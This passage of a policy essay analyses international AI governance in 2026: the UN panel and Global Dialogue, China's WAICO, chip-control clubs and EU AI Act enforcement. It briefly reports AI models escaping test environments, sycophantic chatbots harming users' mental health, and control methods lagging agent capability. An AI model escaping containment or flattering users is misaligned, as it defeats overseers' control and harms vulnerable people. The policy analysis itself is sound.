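A shared scientific assessment mainly needs good scientists and access to evidence. Open membership helps its findings gain acceptance, because a government is more likely to trust a panel it helped to appoint, but it may not change the findings much. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a July discussion in which policy experts saw many of the same concerns, including biosecurity and disruption to jobs, in the UN panel's first report and in the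 International AI Safety Report, a separate expert review. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has led both, so the overlap is weaker confirmation than agreement between two unconnected groups would be.

A forum meant to let everyone affected speak must be open to every country, because countries that are excluded won't be heard there.

Technical standards, such as a common test of whether a model will help with a cyberattack, need input from the developers and testers who will use them. A small group can write a standard and let others adopt it, but the group may overlook issues that do not affect its own members, such as how well a model's safeguards work in Swahili.

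Inspection needs the cooperation of the countries that have the data centres. The UN panel attributes roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers to the United States and 15% to China. If those machines are mostly in those two countries, inspectors with access to both could cover most of that power, and a hundred more member countries might add very little. Broad membership would matter more if developers began to move their training elsewhere. Belfield tries to deal with that problem through a closed group, proposing that advanced chips be sold only to countries with certified regulation.

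Sharing the benefits of AI means giving poorer countries access to models, computing power or training. A rich country can do this by itself, but then it decides who gets what. A body in which the recipients have votes could distribute access differently, provided that the countries with these resources joined.

### What the General Assembly set up

The United Nations has taken on the first two of these jobs, assessment and discussion. In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, its members decided to create a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI. They settled the details in the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), also known as resolution 79/325. The Assembly adopted it without a vote on 26 August 2025, so neither the United States nor China had to record a position. No state insisted on a vote, but that does not show that every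 state was in favour.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General holds an open call and recommends 40 people, taking account of expertise, region and gender. The General Assembly then appoints them. No more than two members can share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that might affect their independence, and members must continue to disclose them.

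Under the nationality rule, at most four of the panel's 40 members can be American or Chinese, unless someone holds more than one passport. This makes it hard for either country to dominate the panel. The rule may also exclude some of the people who know frontier models best, although American laboratories also employ experts of other nationalities.

The panel produces one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and can add shorter briefs on particular themes. Its co-chairs can update the General Assembly up to twice a year. The panel synthesises existing research and has no power to test a model or demand a company's records, so it relies largely on what developers choose to reveal about internal deployment.

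The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups. It lasts up to two days and alternates between Geneva and New York. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, choose the main topics and write a summary. The resolution does not give the Dialogue power to make rules. The co-chairs of the 2027 session must also consult governments and agree on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance.

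The General Assembly gave neither body its own budget, and the UN Secretariat must support both "within existing resources and mandates". The resolution also encourages voluntary contributions from states, companies and foundations, and requires that these be public. An AI developer could therefore help fund the panel that assesses the risks of its products.

Military AI falls outside both mandates. The Dialogue therefore cannot take up human control over the use of nuclear weapons or human involvement in military decisions, the two subjects on which American and Chinese leaders have reported an understanding. The boundary will be awkward to apply to frontier models, because a model that finds software vulnerabilities for a bank can also find them for an army.

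### The first report and the Geneva meeting

The panel, which Bengio chairs with the journalist Maria Ressa, released its preliminary report at the start of July 2026. Besides the figures on computing power, Tanner and colleagues highlight its finding that the capacity of AI agents to carry out software tasks doubles roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. At that pace, capacity grows between three and eight times between annual reports. The panel also documented links between chatbots that flatter their users and severe harm to mental health. It argued that rich and poor countries differ in their capacity to influence how AI develops, as well as in their access to it.

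According to the report, policymakers need evidence to govern AI, but by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act. Even so, the co-chairs made no policy recommendations, arguing that these would politicise the panel's work. Leaving them out is a reasonable way to protect a new body from a quarrel between its most powerful members, but it leaves governments to decide what the findings mean for policy.

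Governments had their first chance to do so at the Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. All 193 UN members could take part, but not all seem to have come. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports 163 national delegations and more than 3,000 participants. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports more than 170 countries and over 4,200 participants. On either count, the Dialogue drew far more countries than any other AI meeting described so far.

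The main product was the co-chairs' summary, which records speakers' shared calls for investment in computing power, data and skills, for the protection of children and human rights, and for more cooperation between countries. These calls place no obligation on anyone. In *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), a statement supporting the developing countries' case, the South Centre asked for financing and measurable progress on commitments that states have already made.

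The preparations exposed a problem for the argument from legitimacy. In more than 1,500 written submissions over six months, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Many governments without a frontier developer evidently worry at least as much about missing out on AI as about being harmed by it. An open institution that gave them more influence might spend more on training and data centres, and do less about dangerous models, than some of its supporters expect. Those governments could fairly reply that falling behind is also a harm and is already happening.

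The United States took part at working level. Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, spoke about adoption, economic growth and deployment that preserves liberty. Her remarks fit Kratsios's September warning against letting international dialogue turn into global governance. According to Tanner and colleagues' summary, Roberto Viola of the European Commission instead called for independent science that governments could rely on and warned them not to compete by lowering standards.

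China focused on courting other countries. Semafor's *Token diplomacy* describes Chinese officials and executives meeting ministers from Pakistan, Russia, Zambia and elsewhere in a room below the main stage of a UN conference. They argued that open-source AI could help those countries' economies. At another UN summit in Geneva that week, a Chinese research academy launched an initiative inviting organisations worldwide to pool their methods of evaluating models.

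Opinions of the Dialogue are mixed. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) calls it a rare opportunity at a time when other routes to cooperation are narrowing. In the expert discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise, several participants saw it as a first real chance for Global South governments to shape AI governance, while others found the debate abstract.

### China's organisation in Shanghai

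Nine days after the Geneva session ended, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China's premier, Li Qiang, had proposed the organization a year earlier. In *China's Pivot on Global AI*, Basu (2026) sees Beijing's AI diplomacy shifting from a focus on infrastructure and technical standards to a broader attempt to reshape the norms and institutions of AI governance.

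Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared the proposal with 14 other international arrangements shortly before the signing. Four of the five researchers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. They recorded who could join each arrangement and scored the emphasis it placed on various principles at 0, 0.5 or 1. They then calculated its orientation as

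(sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety).

They also scored each arrangement from 0 to 5 on how much of its institutional structure was in place, with one point each for a published charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a clear membership. For a law such as the EU AI Act, the score reflects the institutional structure for carrying it out.

| Arrangement | Who can join | Orientation | Machinery in place |
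|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | Any state | +2.0 | 1 |
| BRICS statement on AI | A club of states | +2.0 | 1 |
| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics | Any state | +1.0 | 3 |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | Any state | 0 | 3 |
| Global Partnership on AI | States that share certain values | −1.0 | 4 |
| EU AI Act | EU members | −2.0 | 5 |

Guey and colleagues conclude that WAICO is designed to fill a role that no existing organisation fills. It would admit any sovereign state, whatever its values or type of government, and put development first. Western-led groups tend to choose members by shared values and focus on rights and safety. The Council of Europe's AI convention, for example, ties AI governance to human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

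The contrast with Western groups is convincing, but the contrast with the UN system depends partly on how the score is calculated. The formula adds three principles and subtracts two, so an arrangement that gave full weight to all five would score +1 rather than 0. UNESCO's recommendation also scores +1, is open to every state and has the top mark for emphasis on development. Guey and colleagues treat it as close to the centre, which leaves only WAICO and an earlier Chinese declaration in their corner of the chart. WAICO would look less distinctive if the line were drawn a little further to the left.

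The agreement has since specified some of WAICO's design. It makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The agreement also covers the organisation's functions, structure, membership and decision-making procedures, according to a report by the state broadcaster CCTV. WAICO would therefore probably score higher on machinery today, although the CCTV report mentions no budget.

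WAICO's first priority is building capacity in developing countries through training, technical cooperation and joint research. It will also match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and encourage open-source projects. It is also meant to support the United Nations and help carry out the Global Digital Compact. None of this work includes inspections or limits on training AI models. CCTV describes a platform for exchange and cooperation that will place no "unnecessary" constraints on members' AI development. Members can still cooperate with whomever they like.

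WAICO follows the purposes of the UN Charter, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended the signing, but it is not a UN body. The Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* describes it as running alongside the UN process. The UN could host general debate while WAICO provides practical help, but the two could also compete for the attention of developing countries. Guey and colleagues think the evidence best fits a coordinating role for WAICO, in which members of the Global South agree on a position in Shanghai and then take it to larger forums.

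Eight more countries signed at the end of July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. China's legislature voted to ratify the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later, Xinhua reported, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China was the first to ratify and that WAICO had 38 founding members. He spoke of getting the organisation up and running as work still to be done.

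Guey and colleagues predicted that WAICO would attract mainly developing countries and overlap little with the Global Partnership on AI. The early membership broadly fits that prediction. Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia were among the first to sign, and the Asia Society found no major Western democracy on the list. An organisation that is formally open to every country can still end up with members from one side of a political divide.

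The American critic Cronin argues in *How US Can Counter China's Emerging Tech Trap* that WAICO, combined with Chinese models, training, standards and infrastructure, could also leave countries dependent on Chinese technology. The concern is reasonable because China, WAICO's host, is also a leading supplier. But many of these countries already depend on American chatbots and American-designed chips, and a second supplier could give them more room to bargain. The risk will depend largely on whether members can switch suppliers later, which is easier with an open model they run themselves than with a data centre that a foreign company maintains.

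### Vetoes and absent powers

An institution that decides by consensus gives its least willing member a veto. If 192 states wanted developers to report within 24 hours whenever a model escaped from a test environment, and one state preferred 30 days, the final text might well require only that developers report "promptly", with no deadline.

Open institutions can avoid a veto most easily when they require little of states. The General Assembly can adopt a resolution by majority vote, but the resolution does not normally bind a state that objects. The UN panel needs no government's approval for its findings, and it can be frank partly because nobody has to act on them. A treaty can take effect among the states that ratify it, but if a state that stays outside hosts a frontier developer, its absence may matter more than all the ratifications.

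Neither the UN bodies nor WAICO can compel a developer to do anything, though supporters can point out that the dialogue between Washington and Beijing cannot either. An international body can give governments a common account of the risks and make it harder for any of them to claim ignorance. This could be valuable to a country without its own testing institute, but it is much less useful for a model that a company is running internally and has told nobody about.

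The absence of major powers is a harder objection to answer. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, expected American hostility to global AI governance to increase China's influence in international organisations, but thought the organisations themselves might lose influence. He also thought the hard problems require both the United States and China. Events in 2026 have mostly matched his expectations. China has founded an organisation without the United States, and the United States sent an adviser to Geneva to talk about growth.

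An open body can at least keep a place for a government that changes its mind, and it can do some useful work in the meantime. The UN panel can publish a second report without American support, and WAICO can train engineers in Laos. Inspections and limits on training AI models would need American cooperation, because they would have to apply where most of the computing power is.

The UN's arrangements are also provisional. The second Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027. Some participants in the July discussion thought this would be the last session under the current mandate, although the resolution calls for annual meetings. The General Assembly may decide whether to continue both bodies when it reviews the Global Digital Compact during its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027.

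## The case for agreements among a limited group of states

A plurilateral agreement lets willing states go ahead without a reluctant one. In the earlier example of a rule on reporting escaped models, the 192 states that wanted a 24-hour deadline could keep it by writing their own agreement. The reluctant state would lose its veto, but it would not be bound by the agreement. Its absence would matter little if it had no frontier developer and a great deal if it had several.

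A group that wants more members can offer them something outsiders cannot get. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) points to a precedent in finance. In 1989 the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, set up the Financial Action Task Force to write standards against money laundering. The standards were mandatory in practice, because countries that failed to meet them were blacklisted in the financial markets, and few countries can do without foreign banks.

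### What makes an outsider join

Economists use the term "club good" for a benefit that members share and can deny to everyone else. Safety is not a club good, because if ten states stop their developers from training a dangerous model, every country is safer, including those that promised nothing. A state that wants only safety can therefore benefit without joining. The group has to offer states that follow its rules something it can withhold from others, such as chips, trade or access to models. The economist William Nordhaus proposed a similar arrangement for climate policy in 2015, in which members would put a tariff on imports from countries outside the club.

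A state outside the agreement joins when the benefits it could not get elsewhere outweigh the burden of compliance. If *B* is the value of what members receive, *A* is the value of the best substitute available outside and *C* is the burden of following the rules, the state joins when *B* − *A* is greater than *C*.

Suppose a Gulf state wants to build large data centres. For illustration, assume that advanced chips are worth 12 to it and that the burden of compliance would be 5, counting the staff of a new regulator, delays to training and the inconvenience of foreign inspectors.

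| What the state can get outside | Value of the substitute | What membership adds | Net gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 12 | 7 |
| Smuggled chips and rented computing power | 4 | 8 | 3 |
| Good chips from a rival supplier, with no conditions | 10 | 2 | −3 |

The state joins in the first two cases and stays out in the last. The members could then persuade it to join by offering a further benefit worth more than 3, such as early access to frontier models, or by imposing a tariff that would cost it more than 3 if it stayed out. They could also relax the rules until compliance cost less than 2, but its membership would then protect them less.

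Members also lose business when they withhold chips. If refusing to sell to the Gulf state cost them 3 in lost business, and its compliance was worth only 2 to them, they would do better to sell. A government that expected them to give in would wait. The United States has recently been willing to relax its chip controls for the sake of trade, which gives outsiders some reason to try waiting.

### Belfield's four institutions

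Belfield's proposal for a club of states to govern frontier AI is more detailed than most. It has four parts, each with access to advanced chips as the main incentive.

The proposal begins with domestic licensing. Besides giving advance notice and making a safety case, companies might eventually need approval before starting a large training run, as they do for a rocket launch. Auditors of the largest data centres would receive anonymised reports on how the chips were being used. After training, a regulator could refuse to authorise release until independent tests showed that the model was acceptably safe. A government would stop any company that rejected this oversight from accumulating enough chips for a frontier training run.

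An International AI Agency would then harmonise the national systems. Belfield models it on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities and also promotes civilian nuclear power. The AI agency would likewise set and monitor safety standards while helping members share research and access to models. Monitoring could start with checking that companies had published what they promised, and might eventually include inspections of data centres. Trager and colleagues instead propose an agency that would certify whole jurisdictions, as international aviation and shipping bodies do. Belfield's agency would also examine individual companies and data centres.

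The Secure Chips Agreement would penalize violations by allowing only states that the agency had found compliant to buy advanced chips in large quantities. A state that broke the rules would lose its supply but could earn it back. Stockpiling would not help it for long, because new generations of chips make old ones uncompetitive within a few years at most. Only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would have to enforce the ban, since they control the critical steps in production. The rule would apply to roughly one chip in 400,000, so it would not affect ordinary electronics.

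The last part is an allied development project, in which the United States, friendly democracies and the leading companies would pay for data centres and train frontier models together. Belfield compares it to the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the costs but the United States gets first access and benefits most. The F-35 programme is also known for delays and cost overruns. In the AI project, the allies would be consulted but would not have a vote. Chip makers would sell their newest chips to the project first, and perhaps eventually only to the project, which would give private developers a strong reason to join. Belfield ranks the allied project against a private one and a purely national one on seven criteria. It comes first on five, including safety and legitimacy, second on security and last on feasibility.

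The project is hard to reconcile with the other three parts, because governments that owned a frontier developer would have a stake in the models they were supposed to judge. Belfield suggests that the agency could oversee the project, but largely the same allies would run both.

A more immediate problem is that the United States still lacks the licensing system that everything else depends on, since CAISI cannot block a release. An honest agency might therefore have to refuse the United States a certificate, but the other members could hardly deny chips to the country whose companies design them.

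### When the outsider makes its own chips

Belfield accepted that denying chips to a country would encourage it to smuggle them, train models with less compute and build its own supply chain. In 2024, he thought a fully Chinese supply chain was "years if not decades away" and that smuggling was relatively small.

The smuggling estimate now looks too low, given Epoch AI's median estimate that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's AI compute. The evidence on production still mostly supports Belfield. Huawei's expected output in 2026 is less than 4% of Nvidia's. If it were 4% and the ratio doubled every year, Huawei would pass half of Nvidia's output in 2030. This example is not a forecast, but it shows how a club that took five years to negotiate could lose much of its leverage.

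China may not need to come close to Nvidia's output. In 2025 its institutions contributed to almost a third of notable models while having about a tenth of the world's AI compute. Denying a country chips can limit how many frontier models it trains and how widely it can run them, but may not stop it from training one.

The club would also have less influence over other states. If China had good chips to spare and sold them without conditions, the Gulf state in the example would move to the bottom row of the table. Belfield names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large chip buyers that might resent restrictions, and they could afford to change suppliers. Members might slow this down by selling China somewhat older chips, so that China's own chip industry had fewer customers. But China would then get part of the benefit without accepting any of the rules.

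One defence of the Secure Chips Agreement is that it would be less hostile than present policy, because a country could get chips by proving that it regulated its developers. This may make very little difference to China, which could not easily qualify through an agency it did not belong to. Belfield expects the agency to consist of American allies, partly because of fears of Chinese espionage and partly because Beijing objects to the chip controls.

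### The groups that exist

None of the existing groups combines the membership, duties and sanctions that this design needs.

| Group | Members | Duties | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network of government AI testing institutes | Nine countries and the European Commission at its founding | Cooperate on methods of testing | None |
| G7 code of conduct, with reporting through the OECD | G7 governments; companies file the reports | Voluntary | None |
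| US-led coalition discussed at the 2026 G7 summit | Not settled | None agreed | Members might withhold chips and models from outsiders |
| Pax Silica | 25 signatories by August 2026 | Political commitments on supply chains | None |
| Council of Europe AI convention | 21 signatories, one of which had ratified by October 2026 | Binding once in force | Reporting to other parties, but no fines |

The testing institutes have the most technical knowledge. Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Commission founded their network in San Francisco in November 2024. Its mission statement described the members as technical organisations (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation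 and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. It has met in Seoul and produced a document on best practice in testing, as UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* describes. Anyone can read that document, which is useful for safety but gives outsiders no reason to join.

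The G7's main work on AI began in 2023 with the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a code of conduct for developers. Since 2025 companies have been able to answer a questionnaire on how they follow the code, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, publishes the answers. Companies that don't answer face no penalty, but the published answers make it easier to compare developers, and customers or regulators could ask a company why it hasn't answered.

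At the G7 summit in Évian in June 2026, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a US-led coalition to shape international AI rules and standards, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. Amodei wanted its members to cooperate on access to frontier models and on trade in chips and components that excluded China. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, agreed that the United States could lead the coalition. The leaders made no binding commitments.

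A limited group of states could withhold access to advanced models, as the United States did five days before the G7 meeting. It put export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company switched both off worldwide to comply. The restrictions prompted the G7 to discuss a "trusted partner" scheme, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* presents the scheme as a compromise between American restrictions and European pressure for access. France had argued that governments needed powerful models to protect their hospitals, energy networks and water networks.

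A government can cut off access to models overnight, which is one advantage such access has over chips as a benefit for club members. But outsiders can use Chinese open models instead, and withholding a model that finds security flaws can leave them with weaker defences against criminals who also attack members. It is also unclear what a trusted partner must do in return for access. A White House programme of the same name gives selected companies early access to models, and The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* reports uncertainty about how it works.

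Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure AI supply chains, has grown fastest. Seven countries launched it in December 2025, and 25 had signed its declaration by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) reports that it included the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea by June, and Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* also counts Taiwan as a participant. The group therefore already includes all five states needed to enforce a Secure Chips Agreement.

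However, they have agreed to something very different. In June, 35 countries signed a separate statement under the initiative, committing themselves to pro-growth policies over strict AI regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). On 15 November, ten governments, not including the Netherlands or Taiwan, signed a further declaration on protecting sensitive technology and planned five working groups. The declaration creates no treaty obligations or trade bans, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026).

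The money behind Pax Silica is also uncertain. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) found that the State Department had announced that it intended to put $250 million into a fund, but the article could not establish how much the department had spent or whether Congress had approved any of the money. The department also invited bids for a system to verify cargo, starting in Panama, with up to $50 million available. Qualifying shippers would get faster processing. If the system worked, customs officers could use it to look for diverted chips, and members could reserve faster processing for one another as a modest benefit.

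The Council of Europe's convention is the only one of the five designed to be legally binding. The Council of Europe (2026), a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, calls it the first binding international treaty of its kind. The convention opened for signature in September 2024 and had 21 signatories in late October 2026, of which only the EU had ratified it, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe members, according to an encyclopedia article, *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU is not a member, so at least three of the remaining four must come from countries that are.

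Even in force, the convention would do little about frontier models. Under Article 3, a party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security, and national defence is outside its scope. Parties can also choose how to deal with private companies, which build nearly all of these models. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's main obligations directly to companies. The EU will rely on its existing AI Act, so companies there should notice little change.

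### No China, or no duties

Critics can fairly object that China belongs to none of these groups and that the only agreement among them with binding duties is not yet in force. Supporters can answer the first objection better than the second, because how much China's absence matters depends on the rule.

A limit on training is hard to sustain without China. In the earlier game, a state that restrained its developers while its rival raced did worse than if both had raced, whether a catastrophe meant a loss of 30 or 60. A group that slowed only its own developers would be in the same position. Other rules help the members whatever China does. For example, they could require developers to protect model weights from theft. Belfield cites a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND, on which no company had reached the third level in 2024. A developer below that level could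 not be confident of stopping a criminal syndicate or a disloyal employee. Stronger security would reduce the risk of misuse and protect the members' lead, so it would be worthwhile even without a promise from China. The members could agree on common tests and incident reports for similar reasons, although strict tests might delay a release.

Rules agreed among a limited group of states could cover much of AI development if the United States took part, since it has most of the world's AI compute. They would not cover Chinese open models, even when people in member countries download them.

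The lack of duties is harder to excuse. A voluntary group can build trust and expertise, and governments may prefer to see how it works before accepting binding duties. But the testing network has narrowed its focus to measurement, and the June statement under Pax Silica points away from strict regulation. Before the Évian summit, Tech Policy Press expected the G7 to weaken its language on AI governance and concentrate on economic benefits.

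Brookings wants the G7 to accept the companies' offer of common standards, involve governments and civil society in writing them, and make them enforceable. These standards would mostly concern competition, such as giving smaller firms fair access to models and computing power. If the G7 followed this advice, its binding rules on AI companies would not necessarily cover dangerous capabilities.

### Middle powers on their own

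All the groups with any control over chips or frontier models depend heavily on Washington. Fortune (2026) reported that the G7's other members went to Évian worried about relying on American AI and Chinese supply chains. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had said that Europe could not "afford to depend on others" for technologies that keep hospitals and energy grids running. Later that month the Commission signed the Pax Silica declaration on the EU's behalf, so Europe was seeking both independence and a closer partnership with Washington.

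Britain's experience in September showed how little control an ally has over its access to American models. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until the United States had reviewed them, on the grounds that both companies are American, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). It dropped the request about two weeks later, according to a Telegraph report cited in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reported that Britain was also preparing to call for international regulation.

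Middle powers could respond by acting together without Washington or Beijing. They have few frontier AI developers, but they control much of what such developers need, including Dutch lithography machines, Taiwanese chip factories and South Korean memory chips.

Belfield considers a joint project that would combine these resources with British and Canadian researchers and with cheap electricity from Canada, France and Scandinavia. In 2024 the European Commission was reportedly considering a plan to spend €100 billion on AI research over five to seven years, which could have been a starting point. But Belfield expects the data centres for a leading model in 2030 to cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

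A rival project would face obstacles besides money. Taiwan, Japan and South Korea rely on American protection against China, and Belfield doubts that they could replace it themselves or that Britain or France would provide it instead. American licensing rules for foreign-made chips would also keep Taiwan from freely redirecting its best chips to the project. Belfield considers the project a second-best option, useful mainly as a bargaining threat to persuade Washington to include its allies properly.

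A smaller bargain would require less of American allies. American chip controls work only if the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan cooperate. Those governments could join Britain and Canada in asking for guaranteed access to test American models before release, and make their future help with the controls depend on it. Washington, outside the group, would then have to decide whether to comply. Early testing would mean some loss of secrecy and perhaps a few weeks' delay, while losing Dutch or Taiwanese cooperation would severely weaken the chip controls. The allies would still have to convince Washington that they would carry out the threat, even though doing so would strengthen China's chip industry and harm them too.

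## The case for regulating AI where it is sold and used

A government needs only a law passed by its own legislature to set conditions for its own market, whereas allies that want to test American models before release have to bargain with Washington. Even a country with no frontier developer can use such a law to decide what it will accept from developers elsewhere.

If the market is large, such a law may also change products abroad, because a company that alters its product for that market may find it cheaper to sell the altered version everywhere. People in other countries then benefit from a law their own governments had no part in.

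Supporters also think harm is easiest to define for a specific use. A legislature will struggle to say what makes a general-purpose model dangerous, because the same model can write poems and look for tumours on X-rays. The ways an X-ray tool can fail are much clearer. A regulator can give it 1,000 scans with known results, count the tumours it misses and compare that number with how many radiologists miss.

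### Rules on uses and rules on models

Some rules at the point of deployment regulate how AI is used. They bind anyone who uses it for a given purpose, such as an employer screening job applicants, regardless of the model. Other rules regulate the models themselves and bind any developer that offers one in the territory, whatever its customers do with it.

In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, Perault (2025) argues that rules should cover only how AI is used. He notes that governments punish people who commit crimes with computers but have no single law on how to build one. Similarly, American lawmakers encouraged the early internet without regulating its underlying protocols, and the law on murder applies whatever the weapon. Most of the harms that worry legislators, such as fraud and discrimination, are already illegal with or without AI, so he thinks prosecutors need technical training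 and better coordination more than new offences. He also argues that rules on development would mainly burden small companies, which cannot assign dozens of lawyers to compliance. An essay in IEEE Spectrum, *Don't Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use*, takes the same position.

Perault was writing for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in the kind of start-up he wants to protect, but his argument is still good for many ordinary harms. If a lender's software turns down qualified applicants because of their race, the victims and the lender are in the same country, a court can examine the decisions, and compensation can repair much of the damage.

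The case for regulating use is weaker when the culprit cannot be caught or the damage is too large to repair. Punishing someone who has used a model to help make a biological weapon does little for the victims, and the police may never find a hacker who works from abroad. Governments regulate the design and production of medicines and aircraft, partly because a fault can kill many people before a court hears the first case. The comparison with a murder weapon fits the summer's escapes from test environments even less well, because no customer had misused a model.

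Rules on AI use also apply to companies that lack information about the models they use. A bank that buys access to a model is responsible for its lending decisions but cannot examine how the developer trained the model or see the developer's test results. If the law puts every duty on the bank, the bank must either trust the developer or avoid the product. Requiring the developer to share what it knows makes the bank's duties easier to meet, so rules on models can support rules on uses.

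### How the EU reaches a foreign developer

The EU's AI Act, which took effect in 2024, contains both. Suppose again that a company in California has trained a model in Texas and wants to sell online access in Germany.

Under Article 2 of the Act, the rules for general-purpose models apply to any provider that places such a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. For AI systems, such as a recruitment tool built on a model, the Act also covers providers and users outside the EU if someone uses the system's output in the EU. An American agency that uses such a tool to rank applicants for an employer in Berlin could therefore have duties under the Act even if it sells no software in Europe.

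The California company places its model on the market when it first makes the model available in the EU. According to the *General FAQ* from the European Commission, the EU's executive, the company can do so through an API, a download, a cloud service or an application that contains the model. The Commission counts free models as well as paid ones. Some internal use may count too, though lawyers disagree about how far the Act covers unreleased models.

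The company's duties depend on how capable its model is. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is among the most advanced and poses *systemic risk*, meaning risk of harm that could affect the whole EU market. GPT-4 already exceeded this threshold in 2023. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and a company whose model is above it can argue that the model lacks such capabilities.

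A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that its model will reach it. If the Texas run was to use 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the model would reach the threshold a fifth of the way through, and the company would know this when it planned the run. The Commission could therefore receive the notice months before the model had its first German customer, provided the company already intended to sell in Europe.

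Before the launch, the company must appoint a representative in the EU. It must also prepare technical documentation, give businesses that build on the model enough information to meet their own obligations, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Because its model poses systemic risk, it must also:

- test the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses
- assess and reduce the systemic risks
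- report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, without undue delay
- protect the model and the machines that hold it against theft and other security threats.

Open-source developers are exempt from some of the basic duties unless their model poses systemic risk. A company can show compliance by following the EU's code of practice, as most of the relevant developers do, or by persuading the Commission that another method is adequate.

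These duties usually stay with the original developer. A German firm that adapts the model becomes a provider only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the model from Texas, that would be about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, far more than an ordinary business would use to customise a product.

If the Commission suspects a breach, it can first use Article 91 to set a deadline for the company to hand over its records and any other information needed to assess compliance. If that information is not enough, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so.

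The Commission's procedural rules of July 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, define this power broadly. Officials can ask for the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it and every level of access that the company's employees have. They can also make the company switch off logging that would let it watch the evaluation. Without those logs, the company would find it harder to learn what the examiners were testing and prepare the model for it.

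Under Article 93, the Commission can then ask the company to comply with its duties, reduce a risk found in an evaluation, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the company offers suitable commitments instead, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. In an emergency, the procedural rules let the Commission keep a model off the market temporarily before this process ends, if there is a risk of serious damage and the evidence at first sight points to a breach.

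Article 101 backs these powers with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion, even if it did little of its business in Europe. The company must be given at least 21 days to reply before it is fined, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

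### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It planned to start with technical discussions with developers rather than fines. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these discussions as the Commission's "first tool of choice" and says it might use formal powers if they were not sufficient. The Commission also opened one channel for whistleblowers and another for businesses that build on the models (*Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Officials could learn things from these whistleblowers and businesses that a developer would leave out.

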